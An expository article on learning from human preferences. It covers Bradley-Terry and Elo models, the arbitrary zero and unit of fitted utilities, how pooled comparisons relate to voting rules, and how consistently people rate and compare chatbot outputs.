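If the same user had rated the winners 60, 70 and 78 as they appeared, later answers would not change those ratings, even if the user came to regret one. Only a model fitted to the ratings revises its estimates, as it did for the 100-word summary.

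A plot of utility over rounds depends on when the utilities are recorded. If an evaluator logs the winner's utility at the end of each round, the values are 0.34, 0.40 and 0.41, and the system appears to have stopped improving. If the evaluator instead takes the utilities of the same three winning answers from the final fit, the values are −0.06, 0.06 and 0.41, and the system's progress appears to be speeding up.

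We can infer little about the user from either shape. Each winner beat the one before it once, so the data contain no evidence that the third step was larger than the second. The first curve is flat because every newcomer starts from a prior mean of zero and a single win moves it by roughly the same distance. The second curve bends upwards because C's win and loss pull it towards the middle, while D has only a win. In this model the utilities add up to zero after every round, so the average over everything shown so far cannot rise, however good the summaries become.

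The final fit is still better for a plot, because it uses all the answers and puts every round on one scale. The logged values come from three different fits, so the difference between 0.34 and 0.40 is not a measured gain. A plot should be labeled to show whether its values are logged or come from the final fit. It should also show how uncertain each value is, since the latest winner has usually faced the fewest opponents. Readers need the same information to interpret the inferred curves in the study by Ou and colleagues. Repeating an output across rounds strengthens the link between those rounds.

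### The Elo update

Refitting the model after every answer becomes slow when there are many outputs and judges. A cheaper method comes from chess, for which Arpad Elo devised it around 1960. The system keeps one running score for each output. When A beats B, it computes the Bradley-Terry probability p that A would win, given the current scores, and then makes the change

new a = a + k(1 − p)

new b = b − k(1 − p)

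The scores change slightly after an expected win and a lot after an upset. The constant k scales these changes. Chess federations rescale the scores so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, but the calculation is the same. Each update is one small step towards the utilities that best fit the latest result.

With k = 0.5 and all scores starting at zero, an Elo update after A beats B moves A to 0.25 and B to −0.25. If C then beats A, C moves to 0.28 and A to −0.03, while B stays at −0.25. The full model would also have revised B's score. The Elo scores also depend on the order of the answers. If C had beaten A first and A had then beaten B, the final scores would be 0.25 for C, 0.03 for A and −0.28 for B. The full model gives 0.40 for C, 0 for A and −0.40 for B in either order.

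An Elo score changes only when its output takes part in a comparison, so a plot of Elo scores looks more like a fixed record. The old scores are stable only because the method ignores what later answers imply about them. Plain Elo also has no measure of uncertainty, so a score based on two comparisons looks as certain as one based on two hundred.

Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, combine sampling with an approximation to rank students' work. As comparisons come in, they estimate the full posterior by random sampling, which keeps the uncertainty. They use a quick normal approximation to choose the next pair, because otherwise they would have to repeat the sampling for every possible pair and answer.

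### Users who change their minds

All of these models except Elo give an old answer the same weight as a new one. If a user prefers A to B in the first round and B to A in the tenth, the Bradley-Terry model with the priors above gives both a utility of zero. It would do the same for a user who had no preference and picked at random. Similarly, if a user rates the same summary 80 and later 40, a Gaussian process fitted to the ratings gives an estimate near the average, although the drop is still visible in the log.

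One remedy is to use only the most recent answers. With a window of the last five rounds, the model in this example would be fitted only to B's win, which would put B at 0.34 and A at −0.34. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the error of such an estimate into two parts. The first comes from noise and shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds in the window. The second is the total change in the user's utilities during the window, which grows as the window gets longer. A shorter window therefore works better when the user's taste changes quickly than when the user is consistent but noisy, which favors a longer one. Elo's k involves the same trade-off, since a large k makes the scores respond quickly but also fluctuate more.

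Another approach is to model the change. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a version of Bradley-Terry in which each item's strength follows a Gaussian process over time. Such a model can use old answers without treating them as current, but it has more to estimate, and a user who stops after 20 rounds provides little data.

### Differences too small to notice

As a search closes in on the best settings, successive outputs become hard to tell apart, and a user who has to pick one may be guessing. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, let the user answer "no difference" and add a just-noticeable difference, γ, to the model. As in Rao and Kupper's model, the user reports a tie if the perceived difference is below the threshold, but here the noise is normal. With Δ for the true difference in utility,

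P(new preferred) = Φ( (Δ − γ) / (√2 σ) )

P(old preferred) = Φ( (−Δ − γ) / (√2 σ) )

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If √2 σ is 1 and γ is 0.5, two equally good outputs tie 38% of the time. If the new output is better by 1, the user prefers it 69% of the time, reports a tie 24% of the time and prefers the old one 7% of the time.

The threshold also affects what the system shows next. The method compares each new output with the previous one, so the system needs to produce only one output per round. It picks the output whose comparison should reveal the most about the highest utility the user could reach. An output that will probably seem identical to the last one reveals little, and so does one that is sure to win or lose.

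The team designed the method for products that are costly to make and don't keep, and tried it on a food-extrusion process whose samples tasters had to judge before they cooled. On test functions, it clearly outperformed EUBO and another existing method once 10% to 20% of the answers were ties. However, comparing only neighbours can hide a gradual decline. A user may report no difference five times in a row while the output slowly gets worse, and would notice only if the system showed the first output again. The model also doesn't account for the order in which people try the samples.

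Very different outputs can be hard to compare as well. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people answer most reliably when two items are neither nearly identical nor so different that they have no common basis for comparison. In their model, a person's impression of an item is noisier the further the item is from that person's ideal, so the system selects pairs that are a moderate distance apart.

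### Ranking the latest result or the average so far

A user who ranks the same options in every round may be judging how each one did in that round or how it has done on average, and the two kinds of ranking can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a user reads the news every day in two styles, bullets and narrative. On half the days bullets are better by 0.1, and on the other half narrative is better by 1. If the user ranks each day's results, each style comes first half the time, just as it would if bullets had the large advantage and narrative the small one. If the user instead ranks the styles by their average so far, narrative soon comes first every day, because its average lead is 0.45.

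Liu and colleagues turn this into theorems about regret, the total utility an algorithm loses compared with always choosing the single option that turns out best. An algorithm learns successfully if its regret per round shrinks towards zero. For rankings of the latest result, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee this when users rank fairly consistently, even with only two options. For every algorithm, there is some sequence of utilities on which it fails, as in the example of the two styles. Success becomes possible if the total change in the utilities grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

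When users rank options by their average utility so far, success depends on how noisy the rankings are. If the noise is constant and the user ranks every option each round, an algorithm can succeed however much the utilities change. If the user ranks only the options shown, the total change in utilities must also grow more slowly than the cube root of the number of rounds. If the rankings contain almost no noise, success is again impossible in general. Noise helps because users reverse their order more often when two options are close in utility, so the frequency of reversals can be used to estimate the gap. A perfectly consistent user gives the same order whatever the size of the gap.

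These are worst-case results, and a real user is unlikely to produce the sequences that defeat every algorithm. They still matter for how a designer words the question. A designer can ask "Which of these is best?" to learn about the latest result, or "Which style has worked best for you so far?" to learn about the average. The second question can reveal a large but occasional advantage that the first one hides, but its answers are slower to reflect changes. A style that improves sharply in the tenth round may stay at the bottom of the ranking for several more rounds because the first nine lower its average.

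## Can the numbers be compared across rounds, tasks and people?

A designer may want to know whether the fifth round's summaries were better than the first round's, whether a chatbot handles poems better than tax questions, or which of two styles suits the users as a group. Utilities can be used to answer these questions only if they share a zero and a unit, and users' comparisons of outputs fix neither across separate sets of data.

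### Utilities have no natural zero

Suppose we add the same constant m to the utilities of A and B. The Bradley-Terry probability becomes

eᵃ⁺ᵐ / (eᵃ⁺ᵐ + eᵇ⁺ᵐ) = eᵐeᵃ / (eᵐeᵃ + eᵐeᵇ) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The factor eᵐ cancels, so the prediction stays the same. The Plackett-Luce formula for three outputs becomes

eᵃ⁺ᵐ / (eᵃ⁺ᵐ + eᵇ⁺ᵐ + eᶜ⁺ᵐ) × eᵇ⁺ᵐ / (eᵇ⁺ᵐ + eᶜ⁺ᵐ)

and eᵐ cancels from each fraction separately. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 give the order A, B, C a probability of 0.49, and so do utilities of 102, 101 and 100. Allowing ties doesn't help, because the tie term in Davidson's model also grows by a factor of eᵐ.

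The software therefore has to set a zero point. It can give one item a utility of 0, as Bradley did with version 1 in the taste test, or make all the utilities add up to 0. A prior centred on 0 has a similar effect. Depending on the method, a utility of 0 means "as good as the reference item" or "average for this set", but never "worthless" or "barely acceptable".

Ranking more outputs at a time places more of them on a shared scale, which is useful, but it doesn't make that scale absolute. A constant added to every output's utility still cancels, however long the list is.

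### The unit depends on the user's noise

Suppose two users both think summary A is 10 points better than summary B on a scale from 0 to 100, and B is 10 points better than summary C. They differ only in how much their impressions vary from one look to the next. If a user's chance of picking the better summary is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/s)), where gap is the difference in points and s measures the user's noise in points, the Bradley-Terry gap is gap/s.

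| User | Noise (s) | Chance of picking A over B | Fitted gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 10 points | 73% | 1.0 |
| Decisive | 4 points | 92% | 2.5 |

The decisive user's estimated utility gaps are two and a half times as large, even though both users have the same tastes. Comparisons alone can't show whether this user is less noisy than the first or equally noisy but cares two and a half times as much, because multiplying the utilities and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The standard models therefore assume that everyone has the same amount of noise.

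Changing the unit of utility does not change the ratio between two gaps. In both users' fits, for example, A is as far above B as B is above C. However, the ratio of two utilities is meaningless because it depends on where the zero is set, which is arbitrary. An output with a utility of 2 is not twice as good as one with a utility of 1, since utilities of 102 and 101 would fit the same data equally well.

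The unit may also differ between tasks or drift within one session. People probably find two long programs harder to compare than two short summaries. If so, their choices between programs will be noisier, and the same difference in quality will produce a smaller gap in estimated utility. A user who gets tired will produce smaller gaps in later rounds without liking the outputs any less.

Some training methods fit the scale instead of assuming it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one method that fits a separate scale for each comparison and another that fits a distribution of sensitivities across the population. It does not treat a fitted scale as measuring annotators' noise, because people may also disagree when a task is vague or their preferences really differ. Its analysis shows that variation in answer length can affect the fitted scale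 even when preference strength stays the same.

### The comparisons have to form a connected network

The user described earlier ranked summaries A to D in the first round and E to H in the fifth. Adding 5 to the utilities of E, F, G and H does not change the predicted probability of any of these judgments, because none of them compares a summary from the first round with one from the fifth.

All the outputs share a scale only if a chain of comparisons links each one to every other. Fang and colleagues explain that when the outputs are connected in this way, one convention for the zero is enough to identify the utilities. If the outputs fall into separate groups with no comparisons between them, each group beyond the first adds another free constant.

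Software that uses a prior still returns utilities for a disconnected network. If the user ranks the later summaries in the order E, F, G, H, Plackett-Luce with a standard normal prior gives them the same four utilities as A, B, C and D, from 0.59 down to −0.68. E and A appear equally good only because the prior centres each group on zero.

Repeating an output connects the groups. If the system includes A in the fifth round and the user ranks it last, that ranking is evidence that all four new summaries are better than A. Such indirect links are less precise than direct comparisons. Suppose A beats an anchor, X, in 30 of 40 comparisons, and E beats X in 24 of 40. A's estimated utility is then ln 3 above X's and E's is ln 1.5 above X's, so A is 0.69 above E. If the choices are independent, the standard error of that difference is 0.49, so A's lead could easily be due to chance. If the user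 had instead compared A with E directly 40 times, half as many judgments, and picked A two thirds of the time, the estimate would be the same but its standard error would be 0.34.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea of connectivity to reward models, which can score answers that nobody has compared. Their measure of connectivity is low if two scoring functions can agree closely on the training pairs but differ on the answers that matter at test time. They prove an upper bound on the error in the estimated gaps, and this bound rises as connectivity falls.

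They also trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and tested them all on general instruction-following questions from UltraFeedback, one of the four. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time. The model trained on SHP, which had the smallest gaps between scores but the highest connectivity to the test questions, was right 78% of the time. Models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety had larger gaps and lower connectivity, and were right 74% and 75% of the time. Four datasets are too few to establish a general relationship, and of the two safety datasets, the one with lower connectivity did slightly better. But the results suggest that a large dataset can provide little information about a task if its comparisons cover different material.

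### Scores for different prompts

Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. These comparisons don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. We could add 3 to the score of every answer to a tax question and subtract 2 from the score of every answer to a request for a poem without changing any predicted choice between answers to the same prompt.

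The same cancellation makes direct preference optimisation, or DPO, possible. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out its central formula, in which the reward for answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the ideal trained model would give answer y, π_ref(y|x) is the probability before this training, and β controls how close the two models stay. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison and cancels in the difference. DPO never has to calculate it, and the comparisons contain no information about it.

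A reward model still gives every answer a definite score. Its network uses the same weights for all prompts, so the offset for each prompt comes from the network's design and training rather than from anyone's judgment. If a poem scores 2.1 and a tax answer scores 1.4, we can't conclude that the poem is better. To make the scores comparable, annotators would have to compare answers across prompts, for example by judging which answer served its prompt better.

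Prompt offsets don't affect which answer to a given prompt scores highest. They also cancel out when an evaluator compares two chatbots' average scores on the same set of prompts. They do matter if the prompts change between evaluations, or if a developer keeps only training examples that score above a fixed threshold. The threshold might remove good answers to one kind of question and keep poor answers to another.

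### What ratings offer instead

Ratings use the same printed scale for every round, prompt and person, so an evaluator can average the scores for poems and tax answers even if no one has compared a poem with a tax answer. But the scores are comparable only if people use the scale in the same way.

A simple model of a rating is

rating = offset + stretch × quality + noise

A generous user has a high offset, and a user who likes extreme scores has a large stretch. If both can differ freely between people, ratings, like utilities, have no common zero or unit across people. The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary however the user behaves, but whether the zero of a rating scale is meaningful depends on the user's behaviour. Ou and colleagues point out that it may not be, because people can interpret the quality they are rating differently and their earlier scores can influence later ones.

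A common remedy is to standardise each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes differences in offset and stretch, but also real differences in satisfaction. The two users who put summaries A to D in the same order gave them average ratings of 58.75 and 19.25. After standardisation both average zero, so the evaluator can no longer see that the second user may have disliked all four. Standardised ratings keep information about relative gaps, but they are no better than utilities for measuring overall quality.

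### Three users, two answers

Differences between people matter most when a system has to combine their feedback. Suppose three users rate two summaries, A and B, from 0 to 10. Two prefer A by 1 point, and the third prefers B by 4.

| Summary | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.00 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.67 |

B's mean rating is two thirds of a point higher than A's. If the same users only compare the summaries, A wins two comparisons out of three, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers estimates that A's utility is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69.

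Both results are valid because the right choice depends on the aim. B is right if the aim is the highest total satisfaction and a point means the same to all three users. B is also better for protecting the least satisfied user, since its lowest rating is 6 and A's is 4. A is right if the aim is to satisfy the majority or to predict which summary a randomly chosen user will pick. If the system can give users different summaries, it should show A to the first two and B to the third, which raises the mean rating to 7.33.

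The case for B on total satisfaction depends on how the third user uses the scale. If that user's points are worth less than half as much as the others', the 4-point preference for B no longer outweighs the two 1-point preferences for A. A user might also exaggerate to influence the result. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether a large gap reflects a strong preference, exaggeration, or a habit of using a wide range of the scale.

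The pooled gap between the two summaries depends on both how many users prefer A and how consistently each user chooses. The figure of ln 2 comes from assuming that everyone always picks the summary they prefer. If they instead chose according to Bradley-Terry with utilities equal to their ratings, the first two would pick A 73% of the time and the third only 2% of the time. A would then win 49% of all comparisons, and the pooled model would give the two summaries almost equal utilities. With half as much noise, A would win 59%.

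Ratings also reveal disagreements that an average hides. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an abortion policy and a traffic policy that each have 60% approval. On a finer scale, opinions on abortion might cluster at the two extremes while opinions on traffic cluster near the middle.

To find out how best to use such ratings, they asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers from −5 to +5. They then used a few people's answers to predict the distribution of answers in a separate group of 19. A simple method kept the few people's answers unchanged and pulled their distribution towards a prior. A machine-learning model trained on earlier questions predicted as well as the simple method with about 54% fewer people on the 11-point scale and 44% fewer on a 5-point scale, but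 had almost no advantage with yes-or-no answers.

The simple method estimates how many people would answer 0 or lower by counting how many in the sample did so, which ignores the difference between a +1 and a +5. A trained model can use that difference, but it needs earlier questions for which the whole distribution of answers is known, and a new system won't have those. The team also tested the model on attitudes rather than on ratings of AI outputs.

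### What pooled comparisons recover

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the pooled Bradley-Terry order follows the Borda count, a rule from voting theory that ranks outputs by their average probability of beating the others. With more than two outputs, this order can differ from the majority's preference. The theorem assumes plenty of data and that the system shows every pair equally often.

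Suppose five users compare three summaries. Three prefer A to B and B to C, and the other two prefer B to C and C to A. A beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons, so it would win any majority vote. B beats A 40% of the time but beats C every time, which gives it an average of 70% against A's 60%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all three pairs gives utilities of 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. If the system removes C, which no user likes best, refitting the model gives A a utility 0.41 higher than B's.

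The order of the pooled utilities also depends on how often the system shows each pair. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no set of utilities fits the data exactly, training finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often it appears. If the system shows A against B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit changes from B ahead by 0.31 to A ahead by about the same amount, even though no user's preferences have changed. An interactive system that chooses which pairs to show can therefore influence the pooled utilities.

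The Borda count can also disagree with average satisfaction. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, but mentioning it is very valuable to the minority who need it. Pooled comparisons favour leaving the grant out, whereas a model fitted to accurate ratings by least squares would recover the average utility and favour mentioning it. Giving less weight to extreme preferences isn't always bad, though, and the paper warns that following a minority with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

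If the differences between users are like random noise that affects every output in the same way, the pooled order matches the order of average utilities. But that assumption fails when a particular output divides people, as the Pell Grant answer does. The two orders can also differ even when the majority and the average agree on every pair. In the example with five users, suppose the first three rate A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the other two rate them at 0, 2 and 1. A then has the highest average and a majority over both B and C, but the pooled model still puts B first.

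No algorithm can solve this in general from choices alone. The three users in the earlier example would make the same choices if the third preferred B by 1 point instead of 4, but A would then have the higher mean. An algorithm that uses only the choices must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for unlimited comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for DPO, whose trained model also follows the Borda count.

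Combining choices made under different instructions causes a similar problem. In one public dataset, some annotators were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer for 52% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the combined one for 25%. When they trained a model to estimate a distribution of utilities for each answer and scored answers by the low end of that distribution, the figure fell to 13%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

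### Telling disagreement from noise

A developer who knew that users fell into distinct groups could train a model for each group, but anonymous comparisons may not reveal the groups. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows this with a population in which half the users have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. Votes on every pair then split evenly, as they would if all the users were indifferent.

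For example, suppose half the users give short, medium and long summaries utilities of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Choices between any two lengths split 50–50, just as they would if all users were indifferent. But if each user picks the best of all three, short and long summaries get 44% of the picks each and medium ones get 12%, whereas indifferent users would pick each length a third of the time. One choice among three from each user is therefore enough to distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one.

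Chidambaram and colleagues cite a more general theorem from economics. If enough users each choose once among three or more options, their choices can identify the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem requires each user's utility to be a weighted sum of known features, such as length and accuracy. The features must vary enough between options, and the options a user sees must not depend on their tastes. Many varied comparisons from the same user can also identify that user's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

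Their experiment shows a smaller benefit in practice. They simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each user choose once between phrases. When users chose among three phrases instead of two, accuracy rose from 52% to 58% and from 55% to 58% for the opposite personalities, but fell from 65% to 63% for the third. Models trained with the true group labels reached 71% to 77%.

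However, Fang and colleagues report a proof that the win rates of all pairs are usually enough to identify a mixture of two groups, each following Bradley-Terry, if there are at least five items. The exceptions are special cases such as two groups of equal size with opposite tastes. A developer who can safely assume that there are only two groups therefore does not strictly need choices among three items. But real users may not fall into two groups, and a dataset of chatbot answers rarely includes every pair.

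Even an even split on one pair has several possible explanations. Users may hold firm but opposite views, each user may be choosing inconsistently, or nobody may have a preference and the interface forces them to pick. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't separate these explanations, however many the developer collects. They recommend two additions:

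- Ask some people the same question twice. If different people disagree more often than individuals disagree with themselves, some of the disagreement is lasting.
- Let people decline to choose. The share who do so measures how often they have no clear preference.

When answers split evenly, two different people disagree half the time. If individuals also reverse their own answers half the time when asked again, there is no sign of lasting disagreement. If they never reverse them, all of the disagreement is lasting, and personalised models might help. The calculation assumes that only a person's stable tastes link their first and second answers. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will make lasting disagreement look more common than it is, so the repeat question should probably come much later. The option to decline needs separate labels for "equally good" and "I can't judge",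 since the paper's model treats both as the same response.

### Which comparisons are justified

Within one fit to a connected set of comparisons, an evaluator can compare the order of the outputs, the gaps between them and the predicted win rates, as long as the model fits the data. Checking whether two fits agree about the gaps requires a measure that is unaffected by differences in zero and unit. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes correlating the sizes of the gaps in the two fits over many pairs of outputs. This correlation does not show whether the fits put the same output ahead, so an evaluator should also check how often they agree on the winner.

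Comparing rounds requires anchors, and one is often not enough. Suppose the software fits two rounds separately, and both include summaries P and Q.

| Summary | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| P (anchor) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Q (anchor) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Best new summary | 1.6 | 2.7 |

If we use only Q to align the zero points, we add 0.5 to every fifth-round utility. The best new summary then scores 3.2, twice as much as the best one in the first round. But the gap between P and Q has also doubled, which suggests that the user has become more decisive. If we also halve the fifth-round gaps, the best new summary scores 1.6, the same as the best one in the first round.

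Two anchors can't show whether the user became more decisive or came to like P more. A third anchor helps, because a change in decisiveness should scale all the gaps between anchors by the same factor. Fitting both rounds together gives them a common zero, but a standard model would still assume equal noise in both. Anchors also fail if the user's opinion of all of them changes. Someone who has seen better summaries may like every old one less, and comparisons among the old ones won't show this change.

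Some comparisons between people don't require a common scale. For example, an evaluator can report what share of users prefer output A to output B, or whether two users rank the outputs in the same order. Kaufmann and colleagues also avoid a common scale when they use response times, which can indicate preference strength because people often choose faster when their preference is strong. Some people are generally faster than others, so the method ranks response times only within one person or session.

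Adding up utilities or ratings across people always requires an assumption about what makes one person's numbers equal to another's. The evaluator can assume that everyone's responses are equally noisy, that everyone uses the rating scale in the same way, or that the difference between the best and worst option matters equally to everyone. Under the last assumption, each of the three users in the earlier example has a gap of 1 between the two summaries, so A wins, whereas B wins if the evaluator takes their ratings at face value.

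## How consistently do people rate and compare, and at what cost?

Someone who rates the same summary twice may give it 70 and then 60, and someone who compares the same two summaries twice may pick a different winner the second time. The amount of this noise determines how many judgments a system needs and whether ratings or comparisons make better use of a person's time.

### How ratings go wrong

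People not only use the same scale differently, but also give ratings that depend on the order of the trials. *Ratings are Overrated!* (2015), a review of questionnaires in human-computer interaction, reports that people may rate the last trials in a series higher regardless of their content. In an interactive system, this bias is hard to distinguish from real improvement, because ratings would also rise from round to round if the system were succeeding. People can also use earlier outputs as reference points, so that they rate an average summary higher after a bad one than after a good one.

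Ratings also cluster near the top of the scale when most outputs are decent. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate chatbot answers from 1 to 7. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and many got a 7. A user who has already given a 7 cannot give a higher rating to a better answer in the next round.

The review's broadest objection is that ratings are not numbers. Averaging them assumes that each step on the scale is worth the same, and nobody knows whether it is. For example, if one user gives summary A a 5, another gives it a 2, and both give summary B a 4, then B has the higher average, 4 to 3.5. But if both users reserve the 5 for exceptional summaries, so that the five points are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, then A has the higher average, 4.5 to 4.

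The review therefore recommends rankings over ratings. If an experimenter has only ratings, it advises converting them to rankings within each person and never comparing one person's ratings with another's. Its main evidence is a 2011 study by Yannakakis and Hallam in which the same participants gave both kinds of answer, and the ratings showed more inconsistency and stronger order effects. The review argues for one side, but it reports a contrary result from one dataset, where a correlation that assumed equal steps between ratings worked about as well as one that used only their order. Rankings also don't show how high or low a person's ratings would be overall.

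### Correcting the scale

Normalising ratings by subtracting each person's average can do more harm than good when each person rates only a few items. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) quote John Langford, programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who found that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful". They suggest that small samples are a likely difficulty. If papers vary in quality with a standard deviation of 10 points and each reviewer reads four, the average quality of a reviewer's batch varies with a standard deviation of 10/√4, or 5 points. Subtracting each reviewer's average removes these differences in quality along with differences in leniency, so it helps only if leniency varies with a standard deviation of more than 5 points.

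Another correction is to learn the threshold at which each person switches from one rating to the next. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, work out how much data this takes. In their model, all users agree on the order of the items, and each user gives a thumbs-up to every item whose quality exceeds that user's private threshold, with no other error in the ratings. Each user's ratings therefore only split the items into two groups, so the system cannot tell which of two items is better until it finds a user whose threshold lies between them.

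They prove that a near-perfect ranking of n items requires a number of users proportional to n². Suppose there are 100 items, and their qualities and the users' thresholds follow the same distribution. After 100 users, about half of all neighbouring pairs are still unseparated on average. After 10,000 users, about one pair is. Sorting the same items by error-free comparisons takes fewer than 600 answers. A finer scale requires fewer users. A five-point scale, for example, has four thresholds per person, but it would still need about 2,500 users here.

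The researchers also describe an efficient way to question each user. The system asks the user to rate an item near the middle of the current ranking, moves up or down depending on the answer, and repeats this until it finds the user's threshold. It then asks the user to rate every item in that part of the ranking. This takes roughly log n ratings per user, but it doesn't reduce the number of users needed. If a system has only one user and that user's thresholds never move, a five-point scale can sort the outputs into at most five groups, however many rounds the user completes.

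Wang and Shah prove that ratings with unknown scales can be more useful than the rankings they imply, although these results might suggest otherwise. Their simplest case has two papers and two reviewers, with each reviewer scoring one paper chosen at random. Neither reviewer has seen both papers, so a method that uses only rankings is right about which paper is better half the time. Choosing the paper with the higher score is no safer, since one reviewer may give high scores to everything. The paper proves that no fixed rule can guarantee being right more than half the time.

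A randomised rule can. It usually picks the paper with the higher score, and does so more often when the gap is large. If the gap is x, the probability of picking the higher-scoring paper might be

½ (1 + x / (1 + x))

For example, a strict reviewer would give the better paper 3 and the worse one 2, while a generous reviewer would give them 9 and 7. If the strict reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 3 and the worse paper scores 7. With that gap of 4 in favor of the worse paper, the rule picks the better paper only 10% of the time. If the generous reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 9 and 2, a gap of 7, and the rule is right 94% of the time, which brings the average to 52%.

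The rule beats guessing for any two reviewers who each score better papers higher, because whenever the worse paper gets the higher score, swapping the papers between reviewers would give the better paper the higher score by a larger gap. If the reviewers' scores are f and g, and paper A is better than paper B, then f(A) > f(B) and g(A) > g(B), so g(A) − f(B) > g(B) − f(A). A's lead when the second reviewer gets A is therefore larger than B's lead when the first reviewer gets A.

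The practical gain is small. In a simulation, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing when one reviewer was biased, and about 25% fewer when both were accurate. In that second case, picking the higher score would have been right every time. Wang and Shah extend the result to longer rankings, but the improvement shrinks as the list grows. They also limit their claim to careful work such as peer review, where people's scores match how they would rank the items. They note that the two may not match in quick online tasks, and that rankings are often easier and faster to give.

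### Close calls and repeated questions

Comparisons have no scale to misuse, but people still answer them inconsistently, especially when two outputs are close. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. The researchers dropped the person who agreed least with the others. In 63% of the disagreements between two of the remaining five, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found a similar pattern between an AI judge and human annotators in English, Korean and Chinese. When neither called a tie, they picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. Leaving out ties also leaves out many of the hardest pairs, so these figures overstate how well people would agree if they had to choose every time. Without a tie option, an interface records guesses between nearly equal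 outputs as preferences.

The most direct test of consistency is to ask the same person the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people prefer chatbot answers that use stored memories about them. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories and compared answers written with and without the memories on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

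| First judgment | Same side three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

With only 75 comparisons, the 68.0% would have a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points even if the comparisons were independent. The actual margin is wider because only ten people took part. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, though strong preferences probably do last longer. The researchers also selected pairs that differed substantially, so people may be less consistent about typical pairs. However, the test counts a move to "about the same" as a change, so some participants who changed their answer may not have reversed their preference.

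If every change was a reversal, we would expect a 68% rate from someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If that person compared three outputs in pairs, with an 80% chance of choosing the better one each time, their choices would form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) 16% of the time, compared with 25% for pure guessing.

Some cycles are more than noise. Bansal and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described in 1969 how cycles can arise when people ignore small differences. For example, a user might always choose the more detailed of two summaries when it is only slightly longer. After several such choices, the latest summary is so much longer than the first that the user prefers the first. A system that compares only successive outputs would miss this cycle, just as it can miss a gradual decline.

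Retests of ratings are also hard to interpret. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then later rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and no rating changed by more than one point. Because they judged similarity rather than quality, this result can't be compared with the 68.0%. *Personalized Recommendations via Active Utility-based Pairwise Sampling* (Boroomand and Wright, 2025) cites earlier studies in which comparisons were faster than ratings and about 20% more stable over time, but those studies predate modern chatbots.

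### Position on the screen

An output's position can also influence the choice. When Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, as a judge, they showed it every pair twice, once in each order. The model had to pick one answer each time, and the team recorded a tie if it changed its pick, which happened for 47% of the pairs. This result doesn't show how often position changes people's choices. Studies of people often shuffle the order, which stops position from favouring one output but does not measure its effect.

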